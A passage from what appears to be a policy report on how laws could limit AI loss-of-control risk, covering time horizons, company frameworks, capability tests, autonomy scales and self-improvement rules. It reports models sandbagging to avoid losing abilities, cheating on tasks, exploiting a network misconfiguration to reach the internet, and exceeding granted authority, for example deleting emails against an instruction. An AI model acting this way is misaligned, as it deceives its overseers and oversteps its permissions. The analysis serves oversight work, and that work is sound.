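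where P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The number therefore describes the difficulty of the work, and a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person.

A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen, which here is 50 per cent. If β is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. These shorter figures are more relevant to a customer who wants reliable work, but a 50 per cent chance of success is already far too high for a regulator worried about an escape.

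Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Those figures come from tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. Models did less well on work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

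The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the people who set the times were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a legal threshold, which depends on the horizon itself, than for a forecast, which can rely on the trend.

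Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the level of the estimated horizons is far too high for real work. He compared horizons at 80 per cent success, estimated from benchmark scores, with data OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs inside their companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because everyday research is messier than a test task, and Naam's comparison is probably the better guide to a model's usefulness. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because breaking out of a confined network has a clear result and is therefore more like the tests than like everyday research.

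### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. Each framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities would require. The table compares three of the frameworks on the thresholds most closely related to loss of control. It uses the Anthropic version that took effect in July 2026, which the company still listed as current on 2 December; the OpenAI version of April 2025, which the company began to rewrite in August 2026; and the Google DeepMind version of September 2025.

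| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Models could replace all its research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | "High": a capable assistant for every researcher. "Critical": full automation | AI greatly speeds up progress, or could automate any of its AI research teams |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold | Under study, no threshold | No threshold since early 2025 |
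| Undermining supervision | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Under study, no threshold | Enough awareness and stealth to threaten human control (exploratory) |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

All three companies treat automated AI research as a serious threshold, because a model that can do it could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) tests whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also tests whether the company can "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without AI's help, with automation as a plausible cause. If a normal year multiplies the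 effective scale of training by 9, a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 81.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or roughly four- to ninefold. A statute with "doubling research" as a threshold would need to specify which of these quantities must double.

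Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, central records of all critical development work, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It also requires outside review of the company's risk report, but only if the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to go ahead, and the outside reviewers only advise.

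OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", describes a model that has the effect of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". A model rated High needs safeguards before release. The Critical level covers fully automated research, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and a model at that level also needs safeguards during development. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches the thresholds for automated research gets tighter security for its parameters and a written safety case, which an internal body reviews before deployment.

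The companies differ more on how they define the risk of a model undermining supervision. Google DeepMind describes a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". It plans to respond with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the system. A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for acting on its own and for subterfuge. Combining capability with autonomy makes sense as risk analysis, but it means that whether a model crosses the threshold might vary from one office to another.

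None of the three frameworks sets safeguards for autonomous replication alone, although a model that can copy itself to rented machines is among the clearest examples of a system that is hard to bring back under control. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for replication, but the next version dropped it. A company could plausibly argue that its cyber and research thresholds would catch the same models earlier, but an outsider cannot easily check this if the company has not stated the level at which replication would count.

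### One threshold, several verdicts

METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. On 5 November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for the company's research threshold. The next day Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the study, read METR's public findings as showing that the main research threshold had been crossed too. In METR's data, capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

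Anthropic gave its own assessment within the week. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the document accompanying its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's direction rather than a single model.

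So careful people with unusually good access could not settle on a date for crossing the threshold, and the wording allows several. This may not matter much for a company's internal planning, since the company can add safeguards early. If a statute had attached a fine or a ban to the same words, lawyers could have still been arguing about the meaning of "expect" and "plausible" after the model was retired.

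### The end of the unilateral pause

The early frameworks included promises to pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, still allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

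Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026 and gave three reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone (Anthropic, 2026). The ambiguity was worst in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

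The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Some of its commitments still depend on what competitors do. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

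The argument about rivals has some force, because a pause by one company might reduce the total risk very little. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Voluntary frameworks are therefore weakest when a pause would matter most. A binding rule on every developer would not have that weakness, and Anthropic concludes, as many of its critics would, that the best solution is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

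### How the laws use the frameworks

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 let the developer set the thresholds. Each law requires a large developer to have a framework describing how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's transparency section, in the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, similarly requires the developer to identify the thresholds it uses, assess each frontier model against them, and consider the results when deciding whether to deploy the model or use it internally. The developer must also have a third party assess the risk that a model will exceed those thresholds.

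*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind the California law. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check what they claim. The law is partly meant to produce information for later, perhaps stricter, laws. This approach is a reasonable response to the shortage of good thresholds, as long as the frameworks contain something specific enough to check.

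But a duty to follow a framework requires only what the framework says, and the company can change it. Suppose a company promises to pause at a certain level, reaches it, and replaces the promise with a plan to publish a report. California would require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the FRONTIER Act has the same deadline for material changes, but neither forbids the change. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The company also handles its legal duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in the better-known policy.

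The EU's Code of Practice requires more structure. A company that signs it must define tiers of risk for each systemic risk, including loss of control. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also state its criteria for accepting a risk, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk meets the criteria. The company still chooses the tiers and criteria, but having to commit to the next tier in advance makes it harder to loosen its standards after seeing a test result.

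The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Department narrow the companies' freedom. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, and then review them at least once a year. The bill does not specify whether those requirements could include a particular test or score. They might, because they must address every item that a framework has to contain, including the developer's thresholds.

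### Should a statute name a test score?

Alternatively, lawmakers could pick the test and the score. A company could not move this threshold when it became inconvenient, and every developer would face the same one. A court could also apply it without deciding whether progress had plausibly doubled. Better algorithms can let developers train a dangerous model with too little compute to reach a compute threshold, but they do not keep the model below a threshold based on what it can do. As models improve, a fixed score covers too many of them rather than too few, which is tolerable if the only duty is to report.

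One objection to a legal score is that once a high score brings burdensome duties, a developer gains by testing half-heartedly or by training the model to do badly only on the tested tasks. Publishing the tasks would make this easier and could let the answers end up in training data, but keeping them secret would leave developers unsure what the law required of them. A statute would also have to specify the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and the computing budget, since both affect the score.

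Test designers also sometimes misjudge what models find difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of a private test in which models try to find unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 30 per cent of the "Medium" challenges and 39 per cent of the "Hard" ones, and the model before it solved 15 and 17 per cent. A law that attached lighter duties to "medium" ability and heavier ones to "hard" would have ranked the two levels in the wrong order for both models.

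Timing is probably the greater obstacle. Suppose a bill takes 18 months to go from drafting to enforcement and METR's doubling time holds. The horizon doubles 18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 times, and

2^5 = 32,

so a horizon of 27 hours becomes 864 hours, or about five months of full-time human work. A drafter who set the threshold at 100 hours, nearly four times what any public model could do at the time, would see models pass it after about seven months, with eleven months still to go before the law applied. If the doubling time is 10 per cent longer or shorter, growth over the period is 23-fold or 47-fold. The drafter would then have to aim for a capability somewhere between 630 and 1,270 hours without knowing which models would have it, or whether they would be dangerous.

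The measured level is also uncertain. An error of a factor of 2.3 corresponds to just over four months of progress, so models might pass a given horizon that much earlier or later than measured. If Naam is right that real work lags the benchmarks by a factor of about 33, the lag equals five doublings, which take as long as the 18-month process. One could then argue that the law would arrive about on time, but only by luck, and Naam finds that the gap is still growing.

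Having an agency set the number would help, but the horizon would still grow about tenfold between annual reviews. A threshold defined relative to the best current models would never go out of date, but it would not measure whether those models were dangerous. It would be more workable for the statute to require tests for named abilities, including replication and evading oversight, and for an agency to choose the tests and revise the scores. The statute could also require companies to state their thresholds before they run the tests. That removes the need to predict what the best models will be able to do 18 months ahead, and still limits a company's freedom to choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

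A legal ceiling on capability would need even better measures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders argue for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The time horizon compares models with people, but it depends on people who can do the tasks, so it stops working at about the point where such a limit would begin.

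### What the tests can miss

Capability tests quickly become too easy for the best models. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy, its hardest range, to hold "for a lot longer". The range it replaced had withstood every model until April. Once the best models solve every run, a test can no longer show which is more capable or how far above the threshold they are. Irregular's test can still measure some further improvement, since neither of the two models solved any of its "Elite" challenges.

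Replacing a test takes more work as models improve. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. If the tasks had to last 864 hours, it would take 86,400 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Testers can estimate the human times instead, but the scale then loses much of the precision that made it attractive to legislators.

Weak elicitation is a problem because a capability test can show that a model is able to do something but can hardly show that it is not. Claude Mythos Preview completed a range in 3 of 10 attempts in April. If a model succeeds at that rate, a tester who makes only one attempt has a 70 per cent chance of seeing no success, and one who makes five still has about a 17 per cent chance. Results also depend on the token budget. AISI let some models use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones and reported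 how far they got at each budget. Someone with more money, better tools or more patience than the tester may later get better results from the same model, so a low score supports only a provisional conclusion about what the model cannot do.

A model that notices it is being tested may also underperform deliberately, which testers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models that gave wrong answers to multiplication problems after reading that a high score would lead the company to remove some of their abilities. The set-up was artificial and the stakes were low, but it resembles the situation a legal threshold creates, in which a high score brings restrictions.

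Evidence about recent models is more indirect. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning that led METR to think the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but listed among its limitations that they might have more than the company believed and might recognise tests more often than it thought.

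Reading a model's reasoning is the best current check, but it works only while models write down their plans and what they write reflects what they do. Sandbagging also affects the legal tests differently from the other faults. An auditor could find some trace of a saturated test or a small budget, but a model that hides an ability well leaves the same record as one that lacks it. Whether a model would hide an ability depends on its goals, which a capability test does not measure.

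### Who gets to test

Outside testers depend on the developer for early access, versions without safeguards, a large computing allowance and often a view of the model's reasoning, and almost everything described here requires such help. METR's assessment of GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and handled the model. METR considered this an advance because the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading, but that confidence depended on the answers being accurate.

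Access can also come with limits on publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded about the threshold, but they cannot check most of its reasons. A regulator with the power to demand the full report and a duty to keep it confidential could check them without exposing trade secrets.

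The United States has no such regulator for capability tests. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal testing of frontier models. Government testers can bring skills and classified knowledge that private ones lack, and a company may welcome them because a good result reassures customers. But the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well or already test carefully, so the government may learn least about the models that worry it most. It may also learn little about models that a company keeps for its own research and never submits, yet Anthropic recognises in its own policy that sabotage is most likely to matter in the near term when AI systems work inside AI companies.

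## Limits on autonomy

A capability test records what a model can do with the tools its testers give it. After release, each user decides which tools the model gets and how closely anyone watches it. Lawmakers could limit a model's autonomy without establishing how capable it is or what it is inclined to do, but they would still have to define autonomy and decide how much is too much.

### What a law could name

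Autonomy has at least four parts that a statute could regulate separately: the setting in which people use a system, the tools and accounts it can reach, the actions it may take without approval, and the time it runs unattended. Suppose a hotel chain has an agent that answers guests' emails. It works at the booking desk and can reach one mailbox and the reservations database. It may move a booking without approval, but a member of staff must approve refunds. It runs unattended for eight hours overnight. The chain could change any of these four parts without changing the model.

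The Loss of Control Playbook, by Stix and colleagues, asks policymakers to concentrate on an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The *deployment context* is what the system is used for and the environment where it is used. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps it select targets are in the same environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. *Affordances* are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access. *Permissions* are its authorisations to use those resources. For example, a system that can reach a social media site may be allowed to read posts but not to publish any.

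The Playbook favors external factors, such as tools and permissions, because an operator can restrict them without waiting for experts to agree on which capabilities are dangerous, and at what level. It advises operators to ask whether the task needs each affordance, work out everything it would make possible, and then grant the narrowest permissions that still let the system do its job. Computer security experts have long called this the principle of least privilege.

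Counting an agent's tools would be a poor way to apply a limit on autonomy, because an agent with twenty narrow tools may well have less freedom than one with only a command line. A system that can create cloud accounts can give itself more resources, and one that can run any code can act without its user's knowledge.

The framework does not treat time as a separate factor, though it probably should. If the hotel's agent acts every ten seconds, it takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour night, and a mistake made at eleven o'clock can spread until morning. A limit on unattended hours would be easy to write, but faster models would weaken it because they do more in the same number of hours.

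These factors lie outside the model, but they are not necessarily visible outside the company using the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic cannot reliably link a business customer's separate requests into one session, and that people may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic never sees. A regulator would therefore need access to the customer's records. These records exist, and an inspector can check them by trying to reach a forbidden website from the agent's machine. Such checks are necessary because settings can be wrong. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network misconfiguration in September to gain limited access to the internet.

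### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked automation by degree for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation from SAE, an engineering standards body, as evidence that regulation can be based on a scale. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), where each level depends on the role left to the user.

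| Level | The user's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts only on the user's commands |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the user, who can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs a required approval |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while the user can read logs and press an emergency off switch |

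A statute could then, for example, forbid any agent above level 3 from running a water-treatment plant. It would have to include the scale's definitions, because rival scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI at level 2 is a "consultant" that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge.

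A more serious difficulty is that a car does one job, whereas a general-purpose agent does many. In the same hour it may search files at level 5 and pay invoices at level 1. A single level for the whole system would either overstate the danger of the searches or understate that of the payments. A regulator would therefore have to set a level for each kind of action, which amounts to writing a list of permissions.

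The levels also describe arrangements on paper. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates. It lists evidence that a checker could ask for, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them its consequences. A checker can also mix wrong proposals in with the real ones, block them from taking effect, and measure the percentage that reviewers catch.

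### How much freedom people grant

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's study, which covers its programming agent, Claude Code, and the agents that business customers build on its models. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work without a stop lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, those in the top one in a thousand, grew from a minimum of under 25 minutes to one of over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were giving existing models more autonomy. A rule that takes effect only when a developer trains or releases a new model would miss this kind of growth.

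Users grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, though it acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

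Among nearly a million actions by business customers' agents, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these judgements and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is best read as an upper limit. Human involvement appeared less common in actions on complex tasks (67 per cent) than in those on the simplest tasks (87 per cent).

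Users who must approve an AI agent's actions may not check them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic then published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, according to Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user judges each action, would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

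Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product, and paid testers may care less about the files at stake than an owner would. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and doubts that the classifier could stop a malicious software package. Even allowing for these doubts, the experiment counts against any law that requires a person to approve every action, because a company could comply in full and still catch very little.

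People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single step. Vonk notes that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, thirteen times the rate for individual steps. Most of those rejections probably reflected preference rather than danger, but the users must have read the plans. A law that requires human approval only for a few consequential decisions is therefore more likely to get real judgement.

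Businesses sometimes reduce the autonomy they give AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a survey of organisations that deploy agents. In August, 56 per cent of respondents allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. A drop this large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

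SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside their granted authority in 19.2 per cent of test runs. It also describes how Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until she agreed. The agent began deleting them anyway, apparently because her instruction was lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete emails, losing the instruction would have done no harm. A statute should therefore give credit only for limits enforced by software outside the model, not for limits written into the model's instructions.

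Certifying that an agent respects its instructions would be harder, because there is no settled test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A company free to choose its benchmark could probably find one that ranked its model favourably.

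### What the law says about degree

California's SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system has almost the same phrase. This wording lets the definitions cover both a spam filter and an agent that runs for days, but neither law sets levels of autonomy. An annex to the EU Act lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use among the criteria for designating it as posing a systemic risk, but sets no threshold for either.

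SB 53 comes closest to limiting autonomy in its clause on conduct with "no meaningful human oversight", which covers cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. The law does not define "meaningful", so a developer could argue that its supervision qualified and the clause did not apply. A separate clause on models that evade their developer's or user's control would catch some of these cases. The legislature could define "meaningful" by a result, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, though companies might then train their reviewers to spot planted errors.

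In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If Congress left "meaningful" vague without delegating its definition, judges would decide what it meant. But Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so a federal law could order an agency to set autonomy levels for hospitals or power grids. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of the ruling when it argues that Congress now has to settle such definitions itself.

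### Rules that name one action

Some proposals avoid the problem of degree by allowing no autonomy at all for one particular action. The best-known concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred federal spending on launches by autonomous systems without "meaningful human control". Unlike SB 53, the bill defined the phrase. It meant human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. Stix and colleagues would also reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

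A rule that a human must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons is easy to write because a launch is a single event, only a few governments could order one, and hardly anyone wants a machine to decide. Compliance is hard to check because no nuclear power lets its rivals inspect its command systems. The rule also covers only the final decision. A president could make that decision and still depend on software for the warning, the assessment and the list of options, with a few minutes to choose.

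Conventional autonomous weapons show that naming a specific action is not enough to secure a binding limit on it. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for them. Experts have two years to produce a text, but *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The case differs from nuclear launch mostly in how much states would give up, since many armed forces want these weapons.

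A ban on self-replication would place little burden on legitimate users. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on extreme technological risks, asked the White House for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, including those able to self-replicate. That proposal targets an ability, so a regulator would need to test for it. A rule might instead target the act, by forbidding operators to let a system copy its own parameters to any machine they have not approved. The rule must allow copying to approved machines because cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when demand rises.

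A rule against unapproved copying of a model's parameters would not cover an agent that uses its model through a paid service. That agent has no access to the parameters, but it could copy its instructions and memory to a rented server and buy access to the same model from there. A drafter could cover that case by forbidding any unapproved copy that can carry on the agent's work. At a developer's own site, an inspector could enforce the rule on parameters in advance by checking that no agent can both read the parameter files and send them outside. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can make that check for every copy.

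### AI systems that do AI research

Limits are hardest to write for AI research, where autonomy may also matter most. A system that does such research speeds up the development of other capabilities and works close to the code that trains and monitors models. Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes context, alongside critical infrastructure and the military.

Lorica asks whether a coding agent would be engaged in self-improvement if it were used to improve a training pipeline, or if it ran experiments and selected the best results. He distinguishes a bounded improvement from an improvement to the process that generates further improvements. The distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply to daily work. An agent that makes data load 5 per cent faster has made a bounded improvement, but it has also slightly sped up every later experiment. Banning such changes would stop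 most programming at the leading laboratories, where AI writes most of the code. If the ban instead covered only an AI that builds its successor entirely alone, it might never apply, because a company could always keep one person in the process.

A law can name the feared result and let an agency decide what falls under it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a federal bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Those changes are much easier to recognise than self-improvement, since an inspector can establish who altered a monitoring system and whether anyone had authorised it.

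California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would cap the share of computing power that the largest companies devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would also make them wait before using a new model internally to train others, and the state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports, open to independent verification, on how they divide computing between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Also on 7 December, lawmakers announced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators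 introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Computing is easier to measure than self-improvement, but someone still has to classify each job. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model more capable. A company near its cap would have a strong incentive to label such work as safety research. A percentage cap would also allow more restricted work as the company grew. At 20 per cent, a laboratory with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 for restricted work, or 200,000 if it doubled its chips. The quarterly review could correct for this if officials lowered the percentage quickly enough.

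The waiting period avoids most of these labels, because it depends on a date and on whether anyone has used the model for research. It would slow the feedback without stopping it. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, a two-month wait leaves researchers with an assistant about two-thirds as capable as the newest one. Lorica doubts proposals to require three to nine months of public deployment first, since public use may not reveal what a model would do with a laboratory's research tools. He finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a model helps develop its successor, but asks who would set the criteria.

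A statute could also limit autonomy through permissions, letting agents write code and run small experiments but requiring a named person's approval before any system starts a large training run, changes the objective that a model is trained on, or alters the software that monitors it. The statute would not need to define self-improvement. These decisions are also rare enough for people to review properly, unlike permission requests in Claude Code, 97 per cent of which users approve. But thousands of small permitted improvements could still add up to very fast progress.

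Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, objects to focusing regulation on self-improvement. He warns that needless restrictions could impede discoveries that make AI safer and distract governments from greater dangers. He also disputes the common idea that an AI would want to improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But companies already direct their models to do AI research, and a model can follow that instruction without wanting to improve itself. The risk to safety research is the stronger objection, and it favours rules that restrict a few decisions over rules that halt a whole field.

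### Users' settings and developers' own use

Outside the laboratories, millions of people use AI agents, and they can change an agent's autonomy in a minute through software settings. In Claude Code, one keyboard shortcut switches between auto mode and manual approval. An inspector who recorded a user's settings in the morning could not rely on them in the afternoon, and no agency could visit more than a tiny fraction of users.

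However, a few companies choose the defaults. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that new sessions on three subscription plans would start in auto mode a week later unless users had set a different default. Most agencies need more than a week to schedule a hearing. A law could require suppliers to ship agents with safe defaults, keep a record of changes, and block some combinations of permissions, such as unattended access to both a bank account and the open internet. It would not reach people who connect an open-weight model to their own tools.

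Anthropic argues in its February study that it is too early to prescribe particular forms of human involvement. In particular, it expects that a duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it would bear some of that friction, but the experiment with the planted commands supports the conclusion. The study suggests instead that humans should be able to monitor effectively and intervene. This wording has the same drafting problem as SB 53, because "effectively" is no clearer than "meaningful".

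Rules on developers' internal use are far easier to enforce. Becker said his bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, according to Focal News. An agency could know all five well, and could learn more from their reports on internal use. It could require each laboratory to list the accounts and tools that each internal agent can reach, the actions that need approval and the longest permitted run, then test whether these restrictions hold. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers security rules for training the least controversial of the current proposals. OpenAI has described cutting live internet access from the environment where it trains frontier models, adding several layers of isolation, and using its strongest models to attack those defences. An inspector could check each of these measures on site.

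Internal settings can change in a minute, so a yearly inspection would prove little. The agency would need a continuous log of permission changes, kept where neither the AI agents nor the engineers they work for can edit it.

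## Rules about an AI system's goals

Limits on tools and permissions work the same way whatever an agent is trying to do. Lawmakers could drop many of those limits if they could ensure that AI systems pursued only the goals their makers intended, but nobody can yet inspect a trained model and determine what its goal is, or whether it has one.

### How a system comes to pursue something unintended

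A developer trains a language model towards a goal rather than writing the goal into it directly. After initially training the model on text, the developer has it attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more common. The score, or reward, stands in for what the developer wants. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that nobody foresaw.

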